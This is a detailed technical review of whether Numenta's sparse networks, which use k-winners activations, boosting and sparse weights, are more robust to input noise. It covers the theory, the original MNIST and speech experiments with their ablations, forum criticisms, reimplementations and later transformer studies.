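Sparse codes still have an advantage under heavier damage. If half the active bits of the dense pattern move, its overlap with the original drops to 250, the same as for an unrelated pattern. A sparse pattern that loses half its active bits still overlaps the original far more than an unrelated pattern would. Reading a sparse pattern also takes fewer connections, which matters for a neuron with a limited number of synapses and for hardware that skips zeros.

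### What the formula requires of boosting

The formula treats every pattern with the right number of active bits as equally likely. Ahmad and Scheinkman point out that error rates rise as the patterns become less evenly distributed. For a network that mostly receives ten inputs, they put the bound at around 10%. Units that never win also raise the error rate, because they don't help distinguish patterns. With 2,000 units, 24 of them active and θ = 12, the chance of a false match is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. If only 500 of the units ever win, the chance is 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, about 15 million times higher.

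Milder imbalance also does some harm, because it makes unrelated inputs share more winners. If all 700 hidden units won equally often, two unrelated inputs would share 14.3 of their 100 winners on average. If half the units won 1.5 times as often as the target and the rest half as often, the inputs would share 17.9. Boosting is meant to prevent this extra overlap.

Equal win rates are necessary for the formula to hold, but not sufficient. If the 700 units formed seven fixed groups of 100, and the units in each group always won together, the layer would have only seven patterns. Two random inputs would then have a one in seven chance of getting the same pattern. Boosting would not correct this, because every unit would already win at exactly the target rate of one in seven, and boosting acts on each unit's own win rate regardless of which units win together.

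Ahmad and Hawkins state that their equations assume random and uncorrelated activity. They expect sparse codes to tolerate some correlation, and leave other distributions to future work. A classifier needs correlated codes, since two images of the same digit should share more winners than they would by chance.

### From a noisy image to a changed code

The argument so far starts from a code that already contains errors. In the experiments, the noise is in the image or the recording. It changes the units' sums, which can then change which units win the competition and become active. The overlap formula covers neither step, so it cannot be used to predict how much of the code stays the same under a given amount of input noise.

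If four units have sums of 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3 and the top two win, the gap between the weakest winner and the strongest loser is 0.5. If noise shifts each sum by at most 0.2, the second sum stays at or above 1.2 and the third at or below 1.1, so the same units win. In general, the winners stay the same if the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest sums is more than twice the largest shift. If the second and third sums were 1.40 and 1.38 instead, shifts of 0.02 in opposite directions would swap them. With independent random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each sum, the two units trade places 0.02% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 44% of the time when it is 0.02.

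In a large layer there is almost always a near-tie at the cutoff. Suppose the sums of the 700 hidden units follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The 100th and 101st largest are then typically about 0.006 apart, so noise of 0.1 is practically certain to change the winner set. On average, though, about 94 of the 100 winners remain after noise of 0.1 and about 71 after noise of 0.5, compared with the 14 that unrelated inputs share by chance. The overlap argument still applies because it doesn't require the winner set to stay the same.

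Noise replaces a larger share of the winners when selection is sparser. If only the top 1% of units win, noise of 0.5 replaces about 47% of them instead of 29%. Chance overlap also drops, from 14% to 1%, so the sparser code may still be easier to recognise. The overlap formula accounts for the drop in chance overlap but not for the increased replacement of winners.

ReLU has an advantage when a unit switches on or off, because the unit's output is near zero at that point. When a k-winners unit drops out, its output falls to zero from a sizeable value, about 1.07 in the 700-unit example, and another unit's output jumps from zero to the same value. The effect is limited because the swapped units are the weakest of the winners.

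Boosting changes the gap because the layer ranks the boosted values. In the six-unit example used earlier to explain boosting, the second- and third-ranked units were 0.2 apart without it and 0.1 apart with it. The boost factors also multiply the noise, so a fairer measure is how far each sum must shift toward the other before the units swap ranks, which falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Boosting can also separate units that were nearly tied. With the same settings, two units with sums of 1.00 and 0.98 and duty cycles of 0.10 and 0.20 get boosted values of 1.42 and 1.20, and the shift needed to swap them rises from 0.01 to 0.08. Ahmad and Scheinkman do not report the gaps in their trained networks, so it is unclear which effect dominates there.

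Sparse weights don't change the size of random noise in a unit's sum, at least before training. A unit with m connections draws its starting weights from between ±1/√m, so independent noise of variance σ² on each input adds noise of variance σ²/3 to the sum, whatever m is. Sparse weights do reduce the effect of worst-case noise, where an attacker moves every input by ε in the most harmful direction. The sum then shifts by about ε√m/2, which is 16ε for 1,024 connections and 8.8ε for 307.

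### What theorems say about stability

The theorem that deals most directly with k-winners layers seems at first to refute the idea that sparse codes tolerate noise. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) consider a layer with random weights and zero biases. They prove that if the layer is wide enough, a given input will, with high probability, have a different set of winners from any other input that differs from it by more than a set amount in direction, not just in scale. The wider the layer, the smaller the difference that suffices. Xiao and colleagues wanted this instability because it deprives an attacker of the smooth gradients that guide most attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which examines their defence, also attributes large jumps in the network's predictions to drastic changes in which units are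 active.

The theorem is compatible with the arithmetic for the 700-unit layer. It shows only that some change in the winner set becomes certain as the layer widens and the gaps shrink, and that change may be a single unit. The share of winners that noise replaces does not depend on the width. Depth is a more serious worry. Xiao and colleagues argue that a slight change of winners in an early layer can radically reorganise the later layers, and the larger MNIST network has three k-winners layers in a row.

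According to *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014), projecting inputs through random weights onto a larger, sparsely active population amplifies noise in the inputs, and sparser populations amplify it more. This agrees with the 29% and 47% above. When the weights instead reflect how the inputs cluster, a highly sparse population reduces the noise and makes classification easier. If this result carries over to Numenta's networks, their robustness would have to come from what the weights learn, not from sparse activity alone.

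Dekoninck Bruhin and Davies (2022), in *Bioinspired random projections for robust, sparse classification*, are more optimistic about random weights. They model the fruit fly's sense of smell, in which about 50 input channels feed 2,000 cells and inhibition silences 95% of those cells. Their version multiplies the input by a random matrix and keeps the k entries of largest magnitude, whatever their sign. They show that with high probability the distance between two projected inputs is at most a constant times √n times their original distance. This bound applies before the selection, so it limits how far noise can move the projected inputs but does not determine how many units are close enough to the cutoff for noise to change whether they are kept.

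Other theorems guarantee, under strong conditions, that the correct units are selected. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that the input is an exact weighted sum of k elements from a dictionary, and that each unit's weights equal one element. Let all elements have length 1, let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two of them, and let z₁ and zₖ be the largest and smallest of the k coefficients. If kμ ≤ zₖ/(2z₁), the units with the k largest sums are those whose elements are present in the input, because a unit whose element is present has a sum of at least zₖ − kμz₁, and a unit whose element is absent has a sum of at most kμz₁.

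This theorem leaves out noise, which is easy to add. Noise of length ν changes each sum by at most ν, so the selection is still correct if zₖ − 2kμz₁ > 2ν. This is the gap condition again, now with an explicit lower bound on the gap.

The condition is hard to meet. With k = 100 and equal coefficients, μ can be at most 0.005. Among 700 random weight vectors with 1,024 entries each, the largest inner product, μ, would be around 0.15, which allows a k of only 3. The condition is sufficient for correct selection but not necessary, so successful training does not show that the learned elements are dissimilar enough to meet it, although Makhzani and Frey infer that they are. A classifier also does not learn to reconstruct its input from its active units, so there may be no true set of elements for it to recover.

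*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) proves a similar recovery result for ReLU layers. The active units are the right ones, with a probability that rises with the size of the layer, if the weights are close to the dictionary elements, the elements are nearly orthogonal, the non-zero coefficients do not differ too much in size, and the units' constants are suitable.

A theorem by Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, comes closest to supplying the missing step. Their encoder chooses the code that minimizes reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. A dictionary element is inactive if its inner product with the part of the input that the code fails to reconstruct is below λ in absolute value. The encoder gap measures how far below λ these values stay for all but s of the elements. If the gap is more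 than 2ν, no perturbation of length ν or less can move the code by more than ν/√(1 − η), where η is below 1 and is small when the elements are nearly orthogonal. If the classifier's margin is also large enough, the predicted class does not change. Unlike Makhzani and Frey's condition, the gap can be measured on real data, and Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

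Two things separate this result from Numenta's networks. Sulam and colleagues' encoder solves an optimisation problem for each input, so once one element accounts for a stroke, similar elements are less likely to become active. A k-winners layer only ranks the sums, so several similar units can win together. The guarantee also covers only small perturbations, never larger than λ/2, which was 0.10 and 0.15 in the two MNIST models, for inputs of length at most 1. The mildest noise in Ahmad and Scheinkman's MNIST test turns 5% of the pixels nearly white, which changes an image by roughly 45% of its length. Random noise of that size may well be harmless even if a worst-case perturbation of the same size is not, but the theorem does not cover it.

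A simpler guarantee applies to sparse weights, as opposed to sparse activity. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) studies a linear classifier on top of a linear projection. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the predicted class cannot change as long as the margin exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute values of the combined weights. Zeros in the projection tend to make that sum smaller, much as using 307 connections instead of 1,024 lowers the worst-case shift from 16ε to 8.8ε. The guarantee concerns attacks rather than random noise, and it does not involve competition between units.

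## The original experiments and what they isolate

The claim of robustness needs measurements because the theorems do not show how much of a layer's code survives a given amount of input noise. Ahmad and Scheinkman trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten and spoken digits, then tested them on inputs with increasing amounts of noise. They trained each network from ten random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

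### Handwritten digits

Ahmad and Scheinkman made noisy test sets by setting randomly chosen pixels in each of MNIST's 10,000 test images to a constant two standard deviations above the mean brightness. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), MNIST's mean is about 0.13 and its standard deviation about 0.31, so the constant is about 0.75, a light grey. They used eleven noise levels, from 0 to 50% of the pixels in steps of 5%. The noise score is the total number of correct classifications across all eleven levels, so a perfect network would score 110,000 and one that guesses at random would score about 11,000. Dividing the score by 110,000 gives the mean accuracy.

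| Network | Filters | Hidden units | Clean accuracy | Noise score | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 30 | 1,000 | 99.14% | 74,569 ± 3,200 | 67.8% |
| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 30 | 150 | 98.41% | 100,306 ± 1,735 | 91.2% |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 30 and 30 | 1,000 | 99.31% | 97,040 ± 2,853 | 88.2% |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 32 and 64 | 700 | 99.09% | 103,764 ± 1,125 | 94.3% |

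Over ten training runs each, the two-layer sparse network averaged 6,236 errors, about half as many as its dense counterpart, which averaged 12,960. The difference of 6,724 is about seven times its standard error of about 970, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain it.

The sparse network was slightly worse on clean digits, with 91 errors in 10,000 against 69 for the dense network. That difference is far larger than variation between runs would produce. The gap was wider for the one-layer networks, at 159 errors against 86. Ahmad and Scheinkman describe the accuracies as comparable, which is fair for most purposes.

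Adding a second convolutional layer raised the dense network's score by 22,471, over three times the advantage of the two-layer sparse network over the two-layer dense one. With the extra layer, the advantage of sparse networks also shrank from 23 percentage points to 6. The one-layer comparison is hard to interpret because the networks differ so much in size. The dense one has 4.3 million parameters (weights and constants), nearly all in the connections to its 1,000 hidden units, and the sparse one has about 200,000. Some of the 23 points may come from the sparse network's smaller hidden layer.

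Turning half the pixels light grey also raises an image's mean brightness from 0.13 to about 0.44. A filter whose weights add up to a positive number then computes larger sums across the whole image, so more of its outputs become active in a ReLU layer. A k-winners layer keeps the number of active outputs fixed, and a shift that affects all units equally doesn't change which ones win. Part of the k-winners advantage may therefore come from correcting for overall brightness, and that part would not appear under noise that darkens as many pixels as it brightens. Ahmad and Scheinkman used only one kind of noise for images, so their scores don't show how much of the advantage comes from this effect rather than from tolerance to random errors in the code.

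### Taking the sparse network apart

The two-layer networks differ in their convolutional layers, their hidden activations and their hidden weights. To judge how much each part contributes, Ahmad and Scheinkman trained four mixed networks, replacing some sparse parts with dense ones.

| Convolutional layers | Hidden layer | Hidden weight density | Clean accuracy | Noise score | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
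| ReLU, 30 and 30 filters | k-winners, 700 units | 30% | 99.13% | 100,318 ± 2,762 | 91.2% |
| k-winners, 32 and 64 filters | ReLU, 1,000 units | 100% | 98.89% | 102,328 ± 1,720 | 93.0% |
| k-winners, 32 and 64 filters | k-winners, 700 units | 100% | 98.20% | 100,322 ± 2,082 | 91.2% |
| k-winners, 32 and 64 filters | ReLU, 1,000 units | 30% | 98.92% | 70,566 ± 2,857 | 64.2% |

The first mixed network has the dense network's convolutional layers and a sparse hidden layer. It scored 3,278 more than the fully dense network, about half the fully sparse network's advantage. The mixed and fully dense networks both have 30 filters in each convolutional layer, so the gain must come from the hidden layer. But the change to that layer combined k-winners, boosting, sparse weights and a reduction from 1,000 units to 700. The gain is also less certain than the main result, at 2.6 standard errors.

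The opposite arrangement, with sparse convolutional layers and an ordinary hidden layer, gained 5,288 over the dense network. It came within 1,436 of the fully sparse network, a difference of only 2.2 standard errors. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require sparseness in the hidden layer, the only layer where the full design combines k-winners with sparse weights. But the sparse convolutional layers also have more filters, so the gain may not come from competition between filters.

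The other two networks help to separate hidden weights from hidden activations. Together with the fully sparse network and the one with an ordinary hidden layer, they cover all four combinations. All four networks have the same k-winners convolutional layers:

| Noise score | All hidden weights | 30% of hidden weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU hidden layer, 1,000 units | 102,328 | 70,566 |
| k-winners hidden layer, 700 units | 100,322 | 103,764 |

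The k-winners hidden layer scored about 2,000 lower than the ReLU layer with all weights present, but 33,198 higher with 30% of the weights. Removing weights also improved the k-winners version by 3 percentage points and worsened the ReLU version by 29. In the hidden layer, neither sparse weights nor sparse activations improved the score alone, and combining them was only slightly better than using neither.

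The harm to the ReLU version is hard to explain. Its clean accuracy was 98.92%, about the same as with all weights, so it had learned the task. Ahmad and Scheinkman mention the network as an exception but don't explain it. They also give its weight density as 0.3% in the text and 30% in the table. Each hidden unit would have about 307 connections to the 1,024 outputs below at 30%, but only about three at 0.3%, which would make the fragility unsurprising. The 30% figure is more likely, because they give the density of the network with all weights as 1 in the text, which suggests that they meant 0.3 as a fraction and added the percent sign by mistake.

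If the 30% figure is right, the result is a problem for a simple explanation of robustness that Ahmad gave in an interview, Numenta's *Subutai Ahmad on Applying HTM Ideas to Deep Learning* (HTM is Numenta's theory of the neocortex). He said that a change in one part of a dense network affects everything. In a sparse network, most activations and weights are zero, so a change has little effect elsewhere. Each convolutional output in the ReLU network with sparse weights reaches only 30% of the hidden units, yet this network was the least robust of the eight. Ahmad's explanation requires both activations and weights to be sparse, so the result does not refute it, but limiting how far a change can spread was clearly not enough to make this network robust.

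In the forum discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman, a Numenta developer similarly wrote that the robustness comes from combining sparse weights with k-winners and boosting, not from sparse weights alone. The last row of the ablations supports his point that sparse weights alone are not enough. His claim that robustness comes from the combination is too strong, because the network with all its weights still beat the dense network by 3,282, and the network with an ordinary hidden layer beat the dense network by more. The paper's own conclusion that sparsity helps at any level overstates the benefit of sparsity, since sparse hidden weights under a ReLU layer lowered the score by 29 points.

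Ahmad and Scheinkman describe the mixed network, which keeps all its weights, as otherwise identical to the fully sparse one. If that includes the learning rate, they may not have tuned it for the mixed network, which has more than three times as many hidden weights. The mixed network had the lowest clean accuracy of the eight networks and made twice as many errors as the fully sparse one. Poor tuning, rather than the sparse weights, could account for some of the difference between their noise scores.

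### Boosting was always on

None of these comparisons isolates boosting. Ahmad and Scheinkman used a boost strength β of 1.0 or 1.5 in all their sparse simulations. In the mixed networks, they replaced both k-winners and boosting with ReLU in the layers they changed. The networks with an ordinary hidden layer still had boosting in both convolutional layers. A direct test would be to retrain the fully sparse network with β set to zero and everything else unchanged.

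Without boosting, a few units might win for most digits in such a test, and the noise score might fall as the theory predicts. But a layer that must keep 100 of 700 units active for every image might spread its wins widely enough even so, and at β = 1.5 the rule gives silent hidden units only a modest advantage. Ahmad and Scheinkman cite Numenta's work on the spatial pooler for the claim that boosting evens out the wins. They report no duty cycles or layer entropies for the classifiers, so their results do not show how evenly the wins were spread or whether boosting changed that.

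Because of boosting, Ahmad and Scheinkman also trained the sparse networks with very small batches in the first epoch. Small batches mean many more weight updates, each more erratic because it is based on fewer images, which can change what a network learns even in ordinary layers. A dense network trained on the same schedule would have ruled out the schedule as an explanation. The 50% increase in k at inference raises the same problem, but it is a smaller concern because a ReLU layer has no equivalent.

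### Spoken digits

For the second task, Ahmad and Scheinkman used Google Speech Commands, a public collection of 65,000 one-second recordings in which thousands of people say one of 30 words. The networks had to recognise the ten digits from "zero" to "nine". Ahmad and Scheinkman converted each recording into a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy in 32 frequency bands over time. They varied the loudness, speed and pitch of the training recordings and shifted or stretched them in frequency. They left the validation and test recordings unmodified, apart from the noise they later added for the robustness test.

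To add noise, they mixed each test recording A with a random white-noise recording:

A* = (1 − η)A + η · noise

At η = 0.05 the speech recording has 19 times the weight of the noise, and at η = 0.5 the two have equal weight, so the speech becomes quieter and the noise louder as η increases. The difficulty of a given η also depends on how loud the noise recording was before mixing, which Ahmad and Scheinkman do not specify.

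| Network | Hidden units | Hidden activation density | Hidden weight density | Clean accuracy | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 96.37% | 8,730 ± 471 |
| Dense with dropout | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 95.69% | 7,681 ± 368 |
| Sparse | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 96.65% | 11,233 ± 1,013 |
| Super-sparse | 1,500 | 6.7% | 10% | 96.57% | 10,752 ± 942 |

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen units, here half of them, for each training example. On noisy recordings, the sparse network made 29% more correct classifications than the better of the two dense networks, again a difference of about seven standard errors. Unlike on MNIST, its accuracy on clean data was no lower.

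The speech comparison is better controlled than the one on MNIST. The dense and sparse networks both have 64 filters in each convolutional layer and 1,000 hidden units, so a difference in width cannot explain the result. Both use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sums to a standard range during training. Only the sparse network uses k-winners, boosting and sparse hidden weights, and Ahmad and Scheinkman may also have tuned the two networks' training differently. They ran no ablations on speech, so the contribution of each of the three components is unknown for this task.

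Ahmad and Scheinkman do not give the number of test recordings, which is needed to convert the speech scores into percentages. The digits are a third of the 30 words, and about a tenth of the collection's recordings are usually reserved for testing. That would give roughly 2,200 test recordings, or perhaps 2,600 if the digits have more recordings than the average word. The maximum score would then be between 24,200 and 28,600, and mean accuracy would be 39 to 46% for the sparse network, 38 to 44% for the super-sparse one and 31 to 36% for the dense one. If these estimates are about right, even the sparse network misclassified more than half of the recordings on average. It was more robust than the dense network, but not robust enough for a device that has to work in heavy noise.

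Making the hidden layer still sparser did not help. The super-sparse network scored 481 less than the sparse one, about 1.1 standard errors, so the two may be equally robust. Each hidden unit in the super-sparse network has 160 connections to the layer below, compared with 640 in the sparse network and 1,600 in the dense one. Its hidden layer has 240,000 weights in total, 15% of the dense network's 1.6 million, but the network scored 23% higher than the dense one.

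On MNIST, the sparse networks also gave more consistent results than the dense ones, and Ahmad and Scheinkman remark that the mixed networks' noise scores varied more than those of the fully sparse ones. On speech, the sparse network was less consistent than the dense one, with a standard deviation between training runs of 1,013 compared with 471. Sparse layers therefore do not always make training results more predictable, even where they raise the average noise score.

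Like the light grey pixels, white noise increases the input overall, because it has energy in every frequency band and so raises the background level of the whole spectrogram. A layer that ignores such an increase may therefore do better on both tests.

### Criticisms and replies

Readers soon raised several objections in a forum discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper, and Ahmad answered some of them. The most specific objection was that the two-layer sparse network for MNIST has 64 filters in its second convolutional layer while the dense one has 30, so the sparse network may have done better because it could detect more features. Ahmad's reply did not address this point.

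Ahmad and Scheinkman chose the network sizes and learning rates using 10,000 training images set aside for validation, so the dense network's 30 filters were a tuned setting rather than an arbitrary handicap. But if they tuned for clean accuracy, a dense network with 64 filters might be equally accurate on clean digits and more tolerant of noise.

The sparse network has fewer parameters in total than the dense one, about 275,000 against 514,000. But its second convolutional layer passes 1,024 outputs to the hidden layer, compared with 480 in the dense network. About 450 of the 1,024 stay active at inference, so its hidden layer receives almost as many non-zero inputs as the dense network's maximum of 480. Numenta's theory recommends wide layers with few active outputs, so the extra width is part of the proposal, but the comparison does not show whether width alone would have been enough.

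In *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, Timpl, Entezari and colleagues made networks wider and deeper while using sparse weights to keep their capacity fixed. Up to a certain level of sparsity, these networks matched and often outperformed the original dense ones under data corruption, adversarial attack and changes to the weights. This suggests that extra width combined with sparse weights can improve robustness without k-winners layers. Beyond that level, robustness and accuracy fell together because the layers were too loosely connected. The ReLU network in Numenta's ablations was fragile but kept its clean accuracy, so it does not fit this pattern.

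The extra filters may therefore explain part of the gain on MNIST. They cannot explain the half achieved by the mixed network, which has a sparse hidden layer but the same filters as the dense network. The other half appeared only when k-winners and extra filters were added together. Extra filters cannot explain the speech result, because the filter counts are equal.

The critic also objected that the dense MNIST network had no regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely) and expected it to overfit badly. He or she asked why Ahmad and Scheinkman had not used dropout or penalties on large weights. Ahmad replied that they had tried dropout, which helped dense networks a little and hurt sparse ones, and that the high test accuracy showed no sign of overfitting. In the paper, he and Scheinkman add that dropout had to be tuned carefully and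 that even at the best setting, dense networks scored significantly lower than sparse ones.

This only partly answers the objection. A clean accuracy of 99.31% rules out overfitting in the usual sense, but Ahmad and Scheinkman stress that clean accuracy does not predict robustness. It therefore cannot show that stronger regularisation would not make a dense network more robust to noise. They do not report MNIST noise scores with dropout, which makes the claim about the best setting hard to assess, and Ahmad did not address weight penalties.

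On speech, dropout lowered the dense network's noise score by 12%, which the same critic found strange. Ahmad said he was not completely sure of the reason but pointed to batch normalisation, because some people had found that dropout helps little when it is used. That may be right, but the paper reports only one dropout rate for speech, 50%. If the best rate needed careful tuning on MNIST, a result at one rate is weak evidence of what dropout can do on speech. This does not affect the comparison with the dense network trained without dropout.

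The critic also doubted that a small network could reach 96.5 to 97.2% on speech when leading entries in a public competition had reached 97 to 97.5% with much larger networks. Ahmad answered that the last few decimals matter in such competitions and that his networks had not matched the best score. This doubt has little bearing on robustness, because the dense and sparse networks were about equally accurate on clean speech.

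Two objections no longer apply. In the first version of the paper, a graph of accuracy against noise showed the one-layer dense network doing better than the two-layer one, but the table showed the opposite. Ahmad acknowledged that he and Scheinkman had included a very old graph by mistake, and he posted the correct one. The critic had also suspected that the code added noise to the gradients during training, which could have made the sparse networks tolerant of noise for reasons unrelated to sparse codes, but he withdrew this objection after rereading the code.

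The last objection concerns novelty. The critic argued that Numenta's main contribution was a different way to even out activity across units, and that Ahmad and Scheinkman had not compared it with the older method in Makhzani and Frey's winner-take-all autoencoders. Those autoencoders already limited both how many activations a layer keeps for one input and how often each unit is active. For the second limit, they kept only each unit's largest activations across a batch of inputs. In a batch of 100 images with a limit of 5%, for example, each unit would stay active for the five images that drive it most, so every unit would be active equally often without boost factors.

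Another participant objected that those autoencoders learn features first and leave classification to a separate program, whereas Numenta trained the whole classifier at once. In the continued discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman, the critic answered that he had trained such a network end to end and that it had made little difference. A Numenta researcher then agreed that the comparison would be interesting. He also conceded that, unlike dropout, Numenta's method did not improve accuracy on the regular test set, only on noisy inputs.

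The finding that the sparse networks beat the dense ones still holds, but the experiments give no reason to prefer boosting to another method of spreading activity, because they didn't compare the two. They also didn't include a run with β at zero, so they give no reason to use any such method at all.

### The CIFAR-10 results

Later in 2019, Ahmad and Scheinkman presented a version of the paper at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop, adding CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much harder to classify than digits. They report in the abstract that sparse networks were again more robust to random noise than dense ones, with competitive accuracy, but they give no scores there.

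In the interview with Numenta, Ahmad said that the results of the wider set of experiments held on all three datasets and with three kinds of network: a small convolutional network like those above, the much deeper VGG19, and a sparse variant of DenseNet that Numenta called NotSoDenseNet. He gave no figures for these results. He also called the noise result unsurprising because the mathematics guaranteed it. That is an overstatement, since the overlap formula does not cover noise in the input.

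These statements extend the claim to a harder task and deeper networks, but they give no figures for the advantage on CIFAR-10. It could have been closer to the 23 points of the one-layer MNIST networks or to the 6 points that remained with a second layer.

The code that Numenta (2019) released for NotSoDenseNet applies the design to a DenseNet, which is named for the connections between its layers. Within a block, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. By default, Numenta's version has three blocks of 16 layers, and each layer contains two convolutions and adds 12 filters to the next layer's input. The code can replace the ReLU before any convolution with k-winners and can make the convolution's weights sparse. The boost strength β starts at 1.5 and is multiplied by 0.95 at each update.

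All the sparse options are off by default, so the user must choose where to apply them. In an example configuration at the end of the file, the first block is conventional. In the second block, each layer's first activation step keeps 10% of its outputs and the convolution after it has 10% of its weights, while the other half of the layer stays dense. In the third block, the two halves have densities of 10% and 20%. A final k-winners step keeps half of the outputs before classification. The sparseness is therefore concentrated towards the end of the network, whereas the two-layer MNIST network is sparsest in its first layer, at 8.7%.

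This configuration may not be the one behind the workshop results, because it cannot process a CIFAR-10 image. With 32-by-32-pixel images, its three blocks end in 342 filters with 8 by 8 positions each. The final pooling step reduces these to 2 by 2 positions per filter, or 1,368 numbers in total, but the output layer takes only 342. The example only prints the network's structure, so the error does not appear. With four blocks the sizes match, and several default settings in the code also list values for four blocks. Anyone who trained this version on CIFAR-10 must therefore have changed at least one of the example's settings.

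## Tests by others, from reimplementations to larger models

As of December 2026, no peer-reviewed paper appears to have repeated Ahmad and Scheinkman's experiments. The outside evidence consists of one reader's informal tests and studies that put a single part of the design, such as top-k activations or sparse weights, into a larger network. Only the informal tests compare k-winners layers with and without boosting.

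### One reader's reimplementations

The reader who had rebuilt the k-winners layer and tried overriding its gradients also tested its tolerance to noise. In his first test on MNIST, posted in the forum discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman, he set randomly chosen pixels to random values. He compared a plain network, one with dropout, one with batch normalisation and one with a k-winners layer but no boosting. On clean digits the k-winners network scored 94.4%, against 98.4% for the plain one, and at the lowest noise level it was still one point behind. K-winners alone seemed to help once the noise was strong. At level 0.5 the k-winners network scored 54.8%, against 37.3% for the plain network, 21.1% with dropout and 18.5% with batch normalisation.

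He then switched to Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and added a network with boosting. The noise level is the standard deviation of the shift, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. He reported these accuracies, in per cent, in the continued discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman:

| Noise level | Plain | Dropout | Batch normalisation | k-winners | k-winners and boosting |
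|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| 0.05 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 95.7 |
| 0.1 | 94.3 | 77.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 | 95.6 |
| 0.5 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 53.1 | 57.4 | 92.7 |
| 0.8 | 71.7 | 53.8 | 32.9 | 35.8 | 74.2 |

At level 0.5 the boosted network beat the plain one by 7 points and the k-winners network without boosting by 35. If these figures are right, nearly all the benefit comes from boosting, and a k-winners layer without it is worse than no k-winners layer. His first test, however, suggested that a k-winners layer helps even without boosting.

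These figures may not be reliable, though. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is barely visible, yet it lowered the k-winners network's score by 27 points, the dropout network's by 21 and the batch-normalised network's by 36. Doubling the noise to 0.1 lowered each score by less than half a point more. Damage should grow with the noise, so something else probably changed between the clean images and the noisy ones. A preprocessing fault could explain this, for example if the networks learned from images scaled from −1 to 1 but the code that added noise clipped its results to between 0 and 1. The black background would then jump from −1 to 0 at even the smallest noise level, and further noise would change comparatively little.

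In that case, much of the table measures how each network copes with a sudden change of background, which the plain and boosted networks happened to withstand. After the jump, from level 0.05 to 0.5, the boosted network lost 3 points, the plain one 9 and the k-winners network without boosting 14. These losses still favour boosting, but by then the networks were classifying images unlike any they had trained on.

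The figures also varied a good deal between tests. In an earlier test with Gaussian noise at level 0.8, the plain network scored 61.2%, compared with 71.7% in the table, and k-winners alone scored 45.2%, compared with 35.8%. The boosted network led the plain one by 8.5 points in the earlier test, but by only 2.5 in the table. His posts give a single figure for each condition and no boost strength, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

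Later he rewrote the design from scratch in PyTorch. K-winners with boosting still worked very well against noise on MNIST, but a dropout layer protected the network equally well, whereas in the Gaussian table dropout had been 21 points behind at level 0.5. Either one of his implementations was faulty or the result depends heavily on settings that he didn't report. On CIFAR-10, with a deeper network, VGG11, k-winners with boosting gained only about 2%, which he described as "barely anything".

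These posts are not enough to determine what boosting contributes, but they make it doubtful that the advantage on digits is nearly as large on photographs. Ahmad's statement that the CIFAR-10 results held could still be true, since he gave no figures and a gain of two points would be consistent with it.

### Top-k activations in larger networks

Larger tests mostly use ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial damage to the test photographs at five levels of severity. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-controlled test of k-winners activations on these photographs. Li and colleagues used a vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into patches and passes them through 12 layers, each with a block of 3,072 ReLU units. Their modified network keeps only the 128 largest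 activations in each block for each patch, an activation density of 4.2%. They did not add boosting or sparse weights, and they kept all the training settings of the ordinary network.

They tested three kinds of noise. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel, impulse noise replaces some pixels with extreme values, and shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons at a camera sensor. The accuracies under noise are averages over the five severities:

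| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Impulse | Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 74.85% | 39.54% | 37.37% | 38.56% |
| Top-128 transformer | 74.83% | 42.29% | 40.07% | 40.68% |

The top-128 network was 2 to 3 points more accurate than the ordinary transformer under noise and equally accurate on clean photographs. The two networks also have the same width and number of weights, so the doubts about the MNIST comparison don't apply here. But the gain is only 6 to 8% of the accuracy the ordinary transformer loses to noise, whereas the two-layer sparse network of 2019 made about half as many errors as its dense counterpart.

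Part of the reason may be that the ordinary transformer was already sparse. Li and colleagues' main finding is that training alone leaves few ReLU units active, on average 6.3% in a vision transformer of this size, so a limit of 4.2% makes the network only slightly sparser. A fixed k also keeps noise from activating extra units, which would fit their finding that the gains were clearest under heavy noise and with k at 64 or 128.

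The study also bears on whether a network needs boosting to keep its units in use. Li and colleagues counted how often each unit was active in the first layer of T5, a transformer for text, over about 410,000 inputs to the layer. They found that 93.5% of the units were active less than a tenth of the time and a few around half the time, but every unit was active for at least some inputs. So training can keep every unit in some use without any rule that equalises wins. However, T5 is an ordinary ReLU network, in which every unit with a positive sum learns, while a k-winners layer gives a weak unit fewer chances to learn.

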